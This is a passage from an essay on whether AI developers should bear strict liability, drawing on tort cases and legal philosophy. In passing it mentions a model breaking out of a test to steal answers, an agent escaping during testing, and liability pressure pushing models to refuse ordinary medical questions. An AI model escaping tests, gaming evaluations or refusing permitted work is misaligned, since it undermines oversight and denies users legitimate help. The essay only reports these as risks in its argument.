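A more careful version of the argument is that users share responsibility for the risk because they pay for the building of models. Suppose, generously to the developer, that demand from a billion equal users is entirely responsible for some risk of catastrophe. Each user then adds a billionth of that risk to every user's life. Added up over a billion people, the risk each user imposes equals the risk each user bears, so the risks cancel out between users. But several billion other people face the same catastrophe and have added nothing to the risk. The assumption also ignores the developer, whose decisions about training and release affect the risk far more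 than any one customer's subscription does.

Fletcher discussed a similar problem, in which a defective car injures a bystander who then sues the manufacturer. He thought the real issue was whether motorists as a group should pay more for their cars so that bystanders can be compensated. His theory supports making them pay, because motorists endanger pedestrians who do not endanger them in return. If AI developers were strictly liable, they would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers similarly. The fact that AI has many users is then a reason to spread the cost among them through prices rather than leave it with people who don't use AI.

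Widespread use might instead show that the community has accepted the danger, which is how Tilley understands the exemption for common activities. But Tilley warns against inferring too much from widespread use, since pedestrians can't choose streets without driverless cars. At most, a billion users have accepted the risks of using AI, which doesn't mean they have accepted the risks of building it on everyone else's behalf.

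### Payment or protection

Fletcher's argument supports only a claim to compensation. He expressly denied that a violation of equal security allows the victim to stop the activity, since society may need some people to bear more risk than others. On his view, if an AI agent disabled the local power supply and a householder's property was damaged as a result, the householder could recover the loss but could not have stopped the developer from training the model.

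Hansson's test supports a claim not to be exposed to a risk only where the exchange of risks and benefits is unfair. People who never use AI could use the test to demand a larger share of the benefits, a smaller risk or an end to the activity.

When the risk is of property damage, a reliable promise to pay can help make the exchange fair, and it may be the main thing a developer can offer people who want nothing else from it. If the promise is reliable, they can no longer object to being exposed to the risk, but they still have a claim to payment. If the developer can't or won't pay, they can object to the risk itself. When the risk is of killing people on a large scale, a promise to pay could not answer that objection, even if the developer had unlimited money.

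## Taking the benefits and bearing the losses

In the late 1870s, sparks from a steam traction engine on an English highway set fire to a haystack on land beside the road. The owner, who was driving, had taken all reasonable care, but he still had to pay for the hay. The Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Powell v Fall* (1880) because no statute exempted him from the common-law rule. Lord Justice Bramwell also thought the result was fair. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, he reasoned that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the machine doesn't earn enough to cover the damage, it is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

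Suppose one engine earns £200 a year and burns £50 worth of hay. Its owner can pay for the hay and keep £150. Another engine earns £30 and burns £50 worth of hay, so its owner will stop using it once he has to pay.

Bramwell treated the owner's earnings as morally relevant, which they weren't in Fletcher's comparison of risks. People often shorten his reasoning to the slogan that whoever takes the benefits should bear the losses, but the slogan covers at least three arguments. Epstein argued that nobody may keep the gains from an act and leave the losses to strangers. Enterprise liability is the view that a business should bear the losses characteristic of the activity it profits from. Other lawyers want businesses to pay because a business can divide among thousands of customers a loss that would ruin one person. Under all three arguments, the engine's owner pays for the haystack, but in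 other cases, who pays depends on which argument is applied.

### Keeping the gains

Epstein assumed that people act for their own benefit. If an act injures someone else, he thought, the law should treat the injury as if the actor had suffered it. If the sparks had burned the owner's own hay, he would have had to subtract the loss from his earnings. It seems arbitrary that he should be better off because the hay was Powell's. Abbas quotes Epstein's complaint that a defendant who can plead that he was careful will "keep the benefits of his own actions" while a stranger bears the costs.

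Abbas examines whether taking a benefit can ground a duty to pay, using an invented company called Foreseeably Seismic. The company is thinking of extracting gas by fracking, which can set off earthquakes that no known precaution rules out. Its managers judge projects by the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return for the risk taken:

(expected return − return on safe government bonds) ÷ standard deviation of the return

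The standard deviation measures how much the return is likely to vary. In Abbas's first scenario, the company owns most of the land around the site, so the earthquakes would damage its own buildings. It expects a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 6%, and bonds pay 2%, so the ratio is (8 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1. The managers think this is too low and don't drill. In the second scenario, the neighbours own the land, and under negligence law a careful company doesn't have to compensate them for the damage. The expected return rises to 10%, the standard deviation falls to 4%, and the ratio becomes (10 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2. The managers drill. The two scenarios involve the same gas, earthquakes and precautions, and differ only in who owns the damaged buildings.

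Abbas concludes that the drilling company chose to profit from an activity it knew would harm its neighbours. If it doesn't pay them, it uses them merely as a means to its own ends. Abbas thinks this is wrong on almost any moral theory, whether Kantian, libertarian, liberal or rule-utilitarian. Paying the neighbours removes the wrong, so the company may then drill.

On this account, the duty comes from the benefit together with a knowing choice to put others at risk. The benefit alone is not enough. When Powell's haystack burned, other farmers may have sold their hay for a slightly better price, but they owed him nothing because they hadn't endangered his hay.

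Foreseeably Seismic is not quite using its neighbours as a mere means, however. A kidnapper uses a hostage because the plan fails without one, whereas the company would do just as well drilling under empty land. A better complaint is that the company counts as profit some money that should have gone on repairing houses. But this assumes that the cracked walls are one of the company's costs. Coase would have replied that they are equally a cost of having houses near the well, and Abbas leaves that objection for Epstein to answer. A company's profiting is a good reason for it to bear its own costs, but we can't say which costs those are without a view of what the neighbours are entitled to.

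Another difficulty is that victims often benefit too. Farmers hired traction engines to thresh corn, and Powell may have eaten cheaper bread because of them. It seems fair that he should therefore bear some of the loss, as the engine's owner could argue, but only the same share as everyone else who eats the bread. Suppose that engines burn 100 haystacks a year, worth £50 each, and that a million people enjoy cheaper bread. An equal share of the £5,000 loss would be about a penny each. Without strict liability, Powell loses £50 for a benefit that everyone else gets free. If the engines' owners have to pay for the haystacks and then charge more for threshing, Powell pays his penny through the price of bread.

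### Losses that belong to an activity

In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, the American law professor Keating (2001) describes enterprise liability as the view that an activity should bear the costs of its characteristic accidents, and that the people who profit from the activity should share those costs. Keating traces the idea to the workers' compensation laws that England and many American states passed around 1900. These laws compensated injured workers whether or not the employer had been careless.

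Keating sees this as a matter of fair distribution. Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that people who care about fairness in accident law should pay more attention to how it divides the burdens and benefits of risky activities. In *Enterprise Liability*, a later statement of the theory, Keating (2023) adds that most accidental harm in an industrial society is a predictable by-product of its basic productive activities.

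Enterprise liability can make a business pay even for an act that brought it no gain. In 1923, the American law professor Young B. Smith argued that an employer should pay if a chauffeur sent on an errand makes a short detour for his own purposes and hits somebody during it. The employer gets nothing from the detour, but Smith considered such detours a common and normal result of employing chauffeurs.

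The word "characteristic" also limits liability. In a 1968 case, a drunken sailor returning at night to his Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned some wheels on the dock wall. This flooded part of the dock, and the ship slid over and damaged the dock. Judge Henry Friendly made the government pay because sailors coming back drunk is a characteristic risk of running a ship. He would not have held the government liable if the sailor had recognised a security guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

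Some critics say that enterprise liability has no natural limit. Keating replies in *Products Liability as Enterprise Liability* that the theory depends on identifying an activity's characteristic risks as much as negligence law depends on identifying fault. In the 2001 article, he gives the example of a steak knife, which has to be sharp to be useful, so a cut belongs to the activity of using it. A car doesn't need a soft, collapsible frame to be useful, so if a manufacturer uses one and a passenger is badly hurt as a result, the injury belongs to the activity of making cars.

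We can sort some harms from AI in the same way. Defenders need skill at finding flaws in software as much as attackers do, so that skill is like the sharpness of the knife. Most of the harm from its misuse seems to belong to the user's activity. But no customer needs a model that invents a medical diagnosis or breaks out of a test to steal the answers. Those harms seem to belong to the activity of building models, even if the developer took every precaution it knew of. Abilities that only a few customers need, such as designing new pathogens, are harder to sort.

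But enterprise liability doesn't explain why the law singles out dynamite and tigers. Keating presents it as a general alternative to fault, and it would apply to any business whose activity regularly causes accidents. Calabresi, who gave the theory its economic form, concluded in 1961 that it did not support exempting common activities. The theory also doesn't fit a person who keeps one tiger as a pet very well, since there is no business and no profit to share.

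### Dividing a loss among many people

Young B. Smith also clearly stated the argument for loss-spreading. If a workman breaks his leg and his employer owes him nothing, the workman bears the whole loss because he has no way to pass it on. If the employer has to pay, it can buy insurance and add the premium to its prices, so that each customer pays a little. Smith thought the same reasoning applied when an employee injured a stranger. A $50,000 loss might cost a family its home, while 50,000 customers would hardly notice paying a dollar each.

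This is a good reason to spread losses, but it gives little support for charging them first to the person who acted. Powell could have insured his hay, and a farm insurer would have spread the loss just as widely, perhaps more cheaply, since it would know what hay was worth. Keating observes that this kind of insurance spreads losses, but not among the people responsible for them. Farmers who never used an engine would have paid for the fires that engines caused. That is a serious objection for Keating, who thinks the beneficiaries should pay, but not for someone who only wants the loss spread. A government could spread losses more widely still by charging every taxpayer.

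Loss-spreading can also support liability where the economic argument that prices should reflect accident costs gives little reason for it. Calabresi noticed this with losses that are rare but severe. Making an industry pay for them would hardly change its prices, so it would do little to guide what people buy. But because the effect on prices would be so small, the industry could spread the loss very easily, while the victim could not.

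A frontier developer with many paying customers is well placed to spread a loss, but so are the cloud company that rents it computers and the government that taxes it. To justify making the developer bear the loss rather than one of the others, we need a reason to connect the developer with the harm.

### Benefits that go to other people

The strongest objection to Bramwell's reasoning is that an activity may do more good than its owner can charge for. Ramakrishnan, citing a 2008 article by the law professor Keith Hylton, argues that strict liability makes the owner bear all of an activity's costs even when the owner collects only part of its benefits. An activity can then fail Bramwell's test even though society would be better off with it.

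Suppose a company expects to gain $10 million from releasing a model, after all its costs except liability. The release would also have an external benefit of $5 million, meaning a benefit to other people that the company isn't paid for. Even with every reasonable precaution, the expected harm to strangers is $12 million. The benefits total $15 million, so the release would do more good than harm. But under strict liability the company would expect to pay $12 million to gain $10 million, so it would not release the model.

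| Rule | Company | People harmed | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with reasonable care taken | +10 | −12 | +5 | +3 |
| Strict liability (no release) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability and a subsidy of 5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

In the last row, the people who receive the external benefit pay the subsidy through their taxes.

The objection depends on the size of the external benefit. If that benefit were 1 instead of 5, the release would do more harm than good, and strict liability would rightly prevent it. A negligence rule that covered only precautions would allow the release. A jury that could also judge the decision to release might recognize the mistake, but it would have to estimate all three figures.

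Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely, like those of computers and the internet. Liability would also affect how a model behaves and who can buy it, as well as whether it is released. For example, people ask models about safe and unsafe doses of common medicines. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will probably make its model refuse too often, and people with ordinary questions will lose a useful service. A developer might also avoid selling chatbots to the public, because some users have mental-health problems, and sell equally profitable services to businesses instead.

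Abbas answers a similar objection, that strict liability would discourage useful inventions. Abbas argues that companies can raise their prices, and that people should be willing to pay if a product is worth more to society than it costs. This works when the extra benefit goes to customers. If the 5 in the example went to them, the company could charge them 3 more, cover the expected harm and keep 1. But the company collects nothing from people who benefit without being customers, such as hospital patients who are safer because a model helped to repair the hospital's software. Abbas also suggests government help, such as tax rebates for buyers, which is a form of subsidy.

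### Paying for the benefit and charging for the harm

Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, replied to the objection in 2018. He argued that external benefits do not make negligence the better rule for controlling how much of an activity people do, and that in principle the right response is to combine strict liability with subsidies. In the last row of the table, the company pays for the harm, receives a subsidy of 5 for the external benefit and still gains 3, so it releases the model. Any subsidy greater than 2 would be enough in this example.

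Weil agrees, and points out that excusing developers from liability is a badly aimed subsidy. Suppose two models each bring an external benefit of 5, but one has an expected harm of 12 and the other an expected harm of 1. Excusing both developers saves the first developer 12 and the second 1, so the developer of the more dangerous model gets the larger subsidy. Weil thinks excusing developers makes sense only if liability would reduce the benefits by more than it reduces the risk, and if governments have no more precise way to reward the benefits. Weil adds that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, though people can reasonably dispute how well it spends the money.

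Ramakrishnan answers that no realistic subsidy could be precise enough. A user might ask for code that could be used in an attack but will probably be used for something harmless and valuable. If the developer must pay for any attack, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse, however large a general subsidy it receives. To change that decision, the government would have to subsidize particular capabilities in particular circumstances. Legislators are unlikely to create such a scheme, and running it would take great expertise. Ramakrishnan thinks that until one exists, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits.

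This is a good answer to the proposal for general grants, but it does not show that the external benefits of AI are large enough to justify leaving strangers to bear the harm. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024), by the same author, takes nearly the opposite view of the facts. It says that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who have no choice bear most of the risk. If that is right, developers could cover most of the harm by raising prices. Neither writer measures the external benefits, and doing so would be hard.

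The strength of the objection probably depends on what the developer is doing. When a company uses its model internally to speed up its research, most of the benefit goes to the company, at least at first, so the objection is weak. Safety research is an exception because other developers can use the results, and Weil would support it with prizes and other subsidies. With a hosted release, the developer can charge customers but not the strangers who also benefit. With an open-weight release, people can run the model without paying the developer, so nearly all of the benefit may go to others. The objection is strongest in this case, even though the developer has the least control over what people do with the model.

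### Profit made and profit sought

Bramwell's reasoning is awkward to apply to frontier developers, because a developer can take in a great deal of money and still make a loss. For example, a developer might make an operating profit in the second quarter, then have revenue of $10 billion in the third but spend $10.5 billion because it has to rent computing power at short notice and high prices.

If the duty to pay depended on profit, someone injured by one of the company's models in June could recover, but someone injured in the same way in August could not, even though the price of computing has nothing to do with either person's claim. Bramwell would not have accepted the company's loss as an excuse. He thought the case for running a dangerous machine was weaker if its earnings couldn't cover the damage it caused.

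Counting the profit sought makes more sense than counting the profit made. The managers of Foreseeably Seismic decide to drill because of the return they expect, and if their decision wrongs the neighbours, it does so whether or not they find gas. The summary line published with *'Strict liability': The legal standard that could help rein in AI* (2026), an article by the Georgia Tech scholar Deven Desai, describes strict liability as a way to shift risk from the public to "the companies seeking fortunes". A company that seeks a fortune and fails has still exposed people to the risk in pursuit of its own gain.

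But a developer may say that it seeks something other than money. Some frontier developers describe their purpose as benefiting humanity, and a university might publish a model for free. A defender of Epstein could reply that achieving one's purpose is also a benefit. An altruist who drills for gas and gives it all away has still damaged his neighbours' walls in pursuit of his own cause. However, everyone who acts voluntarily has some purpose. If achieving it always counts as a benefit, a careful driver benefits from every journey, and Epstein's argument again applies to almost everybody. The search for profit therefore adds something to the case for holding a commercial developer strictly liable, but little if the developer is a university.

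Enterprise liability deals with the loss-making quarter more easily because it takes into account everyone who gains from the activity. The developer's revenue that quarter covered about 95 cents of each dollar it spent, so its customers as a group paid slightly less than their services cost, and the company's funds covered the rest. Under enterprise liability, the company would first pay for the activity's characteristic harm, then pass some of that cost on to customers through higher prices. Investors would bear the remainder, which seems fair, since they invested in the hope of later gains.

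### Can efficiency defeat the injured person's claim?

In the table, under negligence, the people harmed lose 12 so that the company can gain 10 and others 5. The release was worthwhile because the total is positive, but that does not explain why the people harmed should bear the losses.

Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the injured person and the developer, although he believes it is at the core of tort law. One reason is that some risks from AI, such as a biological catastrophe, are so large that preventing harm and providing benefits may matter far more than justice between two parties to a lawsuit. Another is that both the law and ordinary moral thinking are divided about when fairness favours strict liability. Finally, a liability rule can be unfair to third parties, for example if it keeps defensive tools from people who need them.

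The point about catastrophes is a reason to count everyone's gains and losses, but those losses include the catastrophe itself. If its expected harm is very large, the external benefit may be far too small to justify the release. The point about third parties is stronger, because it bases the objection on the complaints of particular people as well as on totals. If a developer withholds a model that would have protected a power station from attack, identifiable people may lose their electricity or their lives, and they could object to the liability rule on their own behalf. However, most external benefits are less urgent, and people usually have a weaker complaint when they miss a benefit than when they suffer an injury.

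Ramakrishnan accepts limits on what the law may require of an injured person for the sake of others. Some scholars favour making claimants prove carelessness because the lawsuits then expose companies' dangerous practices. He is reluctant to impose that burden on someone whose claim is very probably good, because it would force that person to serve others. He thinks that refusing compensation to avoid suppressing a valuable activity is different. But the uncompensated person may find it hard to see the difference, since in both cases they bear a burden so that others can benefit.

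In 1862, nearly two decades before the haystack case, Bramwell heard a dispute over smoke from a brick kiln and considered the argument that neighbours must put up with such things for the public good. He answered that the public is made up of individuals, and that if something really benefits the public, the people who gain from it can compensate the people who lose and still be better off. He added that nobody thought it right to take a person's land for a railway without paying for it.

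In the example with the model, those who benefit gain 15 and those harmed lose 12, so those who benefit could pay for the whole loss. The external-benefit objection is therefore a reason not to charge the company for everything, but it doesn't justify leaving the loss with the people harmed, because the others who benefit could contribute.

Vaccines are a real case of this kind. Ramakrishnan uses them as evidence that liability can drive valuable products off the market, and quotes a scholar who found that protecting American manufacturers from lawsuits had revived vaccine research. But Congress also created a fund that pays injured people without requiring proof of fault. It finances the fund with a tax on vaccines, currently 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so the people who use vaccines pay for the rare injuries.

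A similar fund for AI would be harder to design, because AI's harms are far more varied than a vaccine's side effects. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public compensation scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but doubts that it should cover only injuries from AI or require claimants to win a lawsuit. He regards such a scheme as a radical reform for legislatures to consider. A court can't create one, so if it accepts the external-benefit objection and excuses a careful developer, the injured person bears the whole loss, even if they gained no more from the model than anyone else.

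## Permission to take a risk on condition of paying for the harm

The railway in Bramwell's example could take a man's land without his agreement, but it had to pay him. Some lawyers and philosophers think about dangerous activities in the same way. On their view, the contractors in Brooklyn were allowed to blast beside Ann Spano's garage, but only on the condition that they pay for any damage.

### A ship and a cabin

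On the night of 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of 50 miles an hour. Her crew signalled for a tug, but none could come, so the crew kept the ship tied up. They replaced each rope that frayed or broke, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. The dock's owners sued, and a jury put the damage at $500.

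In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good judgment by staying at the dock, since no sensible captain would have put out in that storm. The court still made the shipowner pay for the damage because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The majority observed that a starving man may take food without guilt, but should pay for it once he can.

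Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis wrote that a careful crew in a storm had met with an accident, and that people who build a dock and contract to moor ships there take the risk of bad weather. He also found it strange that liability should depend on whether the crew replaced the ropes since, as he read the majority, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gives a similar example. A backpacker caught in a life-threatening blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, where he shelters for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture for heat. Nearly everyone would say that he may do this but must pay for it. Feinberg explains both judgments with Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is infringing it wrongly.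 The backpacker infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it.

Feinberg answers the objection that property rights, properly stated, contain an exception for emergencies, so that the hiker infringes nothing. If that were so, he replies, the owner could expect sympathy or charity from the hiker, but not compensation. This is persuasive for the cabin because almost everybody already accepts that the hiker must pay. It can't settle the case of the careful blaster, because Feinberg infers the owner's right from the hiker's duty to pay, and whether the blaster has such a duty is in dispute.

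### Conditional fault

In 1959 the American law professor Robert Keeton called this idea "conditional fault". The fault lies in doing something dangerous without providing for the harm it may cause. Simons (1992), in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, interprets the idea as a duty to assure others in advance that one will be able to pay, through a bond, insurance or some other security. Simons thinks this explains some strict liability, but not all.

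Requiring contractors to make sure, before they blast, that money will be available to pay for any harm avoids a puzzle about timing. If they blast on Monday and pay on Friday, it would be odd for Friday's payment to decide whether they were entitled to blast on Monday.

Simons identifies faulty conduct partly by asking whether we would want a court to stop it if that were practical. We would want a court to stop a drunk driver, even an insured one, but not a careful blaster. If conditional fault is a real kind of fault, we should want the court to stop a careful blaster who couldn't pay for an accident, but not one who could.

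However, Keeton's phrase does not explain why payment should be a condition of blasting. One could equally say that people may drive, even carefully, only if they pay for every accident they cause. The philosopher Jules Coleman, whose theory Simons was criticising, illustrated conditional permission with a diner who orders a salad and may eat it only if he pays. But the restaurant offered the salad at a price, while Ann Spano never agreed to have her walls damaged in return for payment. The condition needs a reason, such as that the risk was one-sided or that nobody asked her.

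### What the neighbour can complain about

Suppose the contractors' insurer had paid Spano in full a week after the blast. If the only wrong is failing to pay or to provide for payment, she would have nothing left to complain about. But people living near an uninsured blaster would have a complaint from the first day, even if the blasting never damaged their homes.

If the blasting infringed her right, as the hiker infringed the cabin owner's, the contractors owe her some acknowledgement as well as payment, and they needed a good enough reason to override her right. A rich man might blast rock for fun, with great care, and pay promptly for every wall he cracks. His neighbours would surely still object that his fun was not a good enough reason. The idea that he infringed their rights explains this objection better than the idea that he would wrong them only if he failed to pay.

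But Simons doubts that careful blasters or tiger keepers infringe anyone's rights. If a careful keeper infringes a right to bodily integrity when the tiger bites someone, a careful driver who hits a pedestrian would infringe the same right, yet the driver pays nothing. Simons would base strict liability on particular principles of justice, such as Fletcher's concern with one-sided risks, without claiming that the victim had a right not to suffer the harm.

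Goldberg and Zipursky (2016), in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, go further and hold that this branch of the law at times involves no wrong at all. They argue that battery, libel and negligence are wrongs even though the law judges them by demanding, objective standards. They treat liability for abnormally dangerous activities as the one narrow exception, and defend it. On their account, Spano has a claim but no grievance, much like someone claiming on an insurance policy, and the contractors could pay her without admitting that they had done anything wrong. This fits what judges say about lawful and skilful blasting. But it makes it harder to explain why the contractors, rather than a public fund, should pay her, since the usual answer is that people should put right their own wrongs. Keating (2017), in *Is There Really No Liability Without Fault?*, considers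 strict liability a formidable challenge to the wider view that every tort breaches a standard of conduct.

The disagreement affects what people may demand of a dangerous business before it harms anyone. If the business does no wrong, they can only wait for harm to occur and then claim compensation. Under the conditional fault view, they can insist on security for payment in advance. Under the infringement view, they can also insist on a good reason for taking the risk.

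### Why not let people do anything they can pay for?

If paying for harm can make an act permissible, it is hard to see why people may not do whatever they like to one another as long as they pay. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. He described each person's rights as a boundary around them and asked why anyone should ever prohibit crossing it if the person who crosses pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

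One of Nozick's answers is that paying compensation afterwards gives one side all the gain, and he saw no reason why that side should always get it. Suppose contractors would pay up to $10,000 for permission to damage a garage, and its owner would accept $4,000 or more. If the contractors have to ask first, they and the owner will settle on a price between the two figures. If the contractors may do the damage first and pay full compensation later, the owner gets $4,000 and they keep the whole $6,000 gain.

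Another answer is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. A man may think $2,000 a fair payment for a broken arm, but if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Compensation goes only to the people whose arms are broken, so the others who were threatened receive nothing for their fear. By contrast, few people would worry that someone might borrow their car and pay them fully for the inconvenience. Nozick concluded that society has an interest in prohibiting acts that cause such fear, even when the victims would be fully compensated.

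He added that letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation treats people as means, that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that the person who crosses a boundary may be unable to pay.

Nozick also rejected the opposite rule, which would prohibit every crossing without consent. It would expose people to punishment for accidents, and sometimes nobody can obtain consent at a reasonable cost. The victim may be out of reach, or identifying the victim in advance may require a survey of the whole population. He therefore left room for acts that bring great benefits and do not cause general fear, where asking first is impossible or very expensive. He admitted that he had no precise rule, and that allowing acts whose benefits are "great enough" is little help unless society has some way to decide which acts qualify.

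Risks made the problem harder, because one act may carry too small a chance of harm to frighten anybody while many acts together carry a large one. If twenty companies each run an independent 0.5% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.5%. Nozick thought banning all these acts would be too strict, but choosing which to allow seemed to require a central authority, and he was trying to describe a world without one.

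### From an emergency to a business plan

A contractor chooses to bid for the tunnel and a developer chooses to train the model, whereas the crew of the *Reynolds* did not choose the storm, nor the hiker the blizzard. Suppose a company sold winter mountain tours without arranging any shelter, because its guides could always break into cabins and pay later. Few people would accept Feinberg's defence of the hiker from such a company, since it had all summer to ask the owners and offer them rent.

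Limiting payment to the harm done is also easier to justify in an emergency than in ordinary business. During the storm, the dock's owners could have demanded almost the value of the ship, which most people would call extortion. Fixing the payment at the $500 of damage was fair because it kept them from exploiting the emergency. In ordinary business, people share gains by bargaining, and a company that skips the bargain takes its neighbour's share. A promise of compensation is therefore a poor excuse for endangering people without asking them, if the company could have asked.

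The Minnesota decision also fits deliberate damage better than accidents. The majority said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had parted without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. The Brooklyn contractors knew they might crack walls but did not intend to. Still, if a crew should pay for $500 of damage they are certain to cause in saving their ship, it is hard to see why they should not pay for $5,000 of damage after knowingly taking a one-in-ten chance of causing it for the same purpose, since the expected loss is the same. Without a limit such as Fletcher's exemption for mutual risks, this reasoning would make careful drivers pay too.

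Courts let some businesses continue a harmful activity if they pay for the harm. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging the neighbours' land. The New York Court of Appeals would not close a plant worth more than $45 million over $185,000 of permanent damage, so it granted an injunction that would end once the company paid that sum. One judge dissented because he thought the court was in effect licensing a continuing wrong. The second *Restatement* contains a similar rule for nuisances, which is very close to conditional fault. Under this rule, a business that does serious harm may be acting unreasonably if it could afford to compensate its neighbours and keep operating but doesn't compensate them.

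So this permission can extend from emergencies to business, but the cement case had features that a frontier developer can't count on. The court knew what the harm was, who suffered it and roughly what it cost. The neighbours were before the court and could argue about the compensation.

### Substitutes for consent

A developer whose model could help someone start an epidemic cannot ask everyone on earth for consent, as a blaster could ask five neighbours. On Nozick's reasoning, this impossibility strengthens the developer's case for going ahead without consent. But taken alone, that reasoning implies that a company has less need of permission the more people it endangers. Some substitute for consent is needed, and the usual candidate is a decision by a legislature.

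A legislature can hear evidence, weigh benefits and, unlike a private company, bind people who disagree. Nozick said this kind of mechanism was missing. But a statute that lets an activity go ahead does not also establish that the victims should bear its costs. English law tends to treat the two questions as one, since works that Parliament has authorised are normally exempt from the *Rylands* rule. The Minnesota judges treated them separately, noting that public necessity may require the taking of private property but that the public must then pay for it.

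A legislature can also give permission only on behalf of the people it represents. Congress can't consent for a farmer in Kenya, though an engineered disease might reach him as soon as it reaches a voter in Ohio. Inaction by a legislature isn't approval either, so it would be strange to treat the failure of a bill on AI agents as the public's agreement to the risk.

Public acceptance of a risk is even weaker evidence that people consent to it. Nozick wondered whether people who grew up amid frequent random attacks might stop fearing them. If they did, they would have grown used to the attacks without agreeing to them. People may likewise get used to powerful AI because they see no way to stop it.

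A third substitute is an agreement that people would have made. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would accept a system in which everyone may impose normal risks of death on everyone else, since each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick objected that children who die from such risks never get the benefit. With frontier AI, the objection applies to more people, because most of those endangered will never train a model and so gain no freedom worth having from the system.

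None of these substitutes is as good as asking. A statute that followed an informed public debate and required payment to those harmed would come closest, at least for people in the country that passed it.

### What a developer would have to do beforehand

Nozick asked whether someone violates other people's rights by acting without the money or insurance to cover the risk. Nearly everything people do adds some risk for others, so banning all acts without such cover would leave little freedom. Yet he couldn't see why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom. His partial solution applies when society forbids someone to do something common and important, such as driving, because it is especially dangerous when that person does it. The people who gain security should then compensate that person. He did not extend this to a factory that wants to use a very risky process. Training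 a frontier model is much more like the factory's process than like driving, so a government could require a frontier developer to have cover without owing it compensation for the inconvenience.

The cover would have to match the possible loss, not the expected one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will do $20 billion of damage in the next year. The expected loss is $200 million. If the developer sets aside $200 million and the accident happens, the victims will get one cent on the dollar. The developer could instead hold the full amount in a form that it can't spend on chips, or buy insurance from a company with enough other business to survive the claim. If it can do neither, then on Keeton's view it is at fault in going ahead, however careful its engineers are. (For a loss that no payment could make good, no fund would satisfy the condition.)

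The duty would start before release, because an agent can escape during a test, as OpenAI's did, and a thief can steal unreleased weights. A developer would therefore need cover before the first training run or test that could seriously harm outsiders. If it published the weights, it would need cover for as long as the copies remained dangerous.

Victims can't get compensation if they don't know whom to claim it from. Nozick accepted that a system of compensation might have to punish people who cross a boundary and hide the fact. A developer that means to pay should keep records detailed enough to trace what its agents do, promptly tell victims about the harm, and agree not to make them prove carelessness. It should also give its insurer its test results and publish enough of them for outsiders to judge whether its cover is adequate.

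These steps would satisfy conditional fault. If building the model infringes people's rights, the developer also needs a sufficiently good reason to build it. Helping hospitals find new drugs may be such a reason, but beating a competitor to market probably isn't.

### "Others would build it anyway"

A developer may reply that holding back would protect nobody, because a rival would train the same model a few months later. Nozick's definition of full compensation gives this reply some support. Under that definition, compensation is full when it leaves the victim no worse off than if the developer had not acted. If a rival would then have done the same damage, the developer seems to owe nothing.

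A developer should pay for the harm its model does even if a rival's model would otherwise have done the same harm, because the rival would then have owed the payment. Suppose a model does $50,000 of damage to a workshop that a rival's model would otherwise have damaged just as badly. Without the first developer, the workshop's owner would have had the same damage and $50,000 from the rival, so the developer leaves her $50,000 worse off if it doesn't pay. This would not be true if the rival would have escaped payment, but one company's probable default is a poor reason to excuse another.

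A more serious version of the argument concerns permission to build. A careful developer may say that it makes the world safer by building a model before a careless one does. Suppose the careless company's model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster and the careful company's has a 1% chance. If the careful model replaces the careless one, the risk falls to 1%. But if the careless company releases its model anyway, and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is almost 4%. The argument depends on whether the rival stops, and each company in a race can tell itself that it is the careful one. Even if the claim is true, it justifies only building the model, as the storm justified keeping the *Reynolds* at the dock. The developer would still owe compensation for any harm, as the ship's owner did.

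Developers could also argue that the cost of insurance would put them behind rivals who don't buy it, which is a good reason to make every developer buy it. The argument is harder to answer when the rivals are abroad, because a country that required insurance only from its own companies might face the same dangers from foreign developers whom its courts can't reach. A government might then decide that it needs its own developers to stay ahead.

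In that case, the developer claims to act for everyone, like a person who burns down a house to stop a fire from reaching the city. Simons would not make that person pay, because the fire-break serves the whole community. But a frontier developer also keeps the revenue from its model, so it can't claim the full exemption. By Bramwell's reasoning, the city should also help rebuild the house, because it gained from the fire-break.

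## How incentives differ under strict liability and negligence

Economists of law usually defend strict liability by its effect on behaviour. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to release fewer dangerous ones, whatever rights the people at risk may have. These economists compare how people would act under strict liability and negligence, and prefer the rule that leaves society with the most benefit after subtracting the costs of precautions and accidents.

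### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave this argument its standard form. He distinguished how carefully people do something (the care level) from how much of it they do, if any (the activity level). Both affect how many accidents happen. For example, a driver chooses how fast to go (care) and how many miles to drive (activity).

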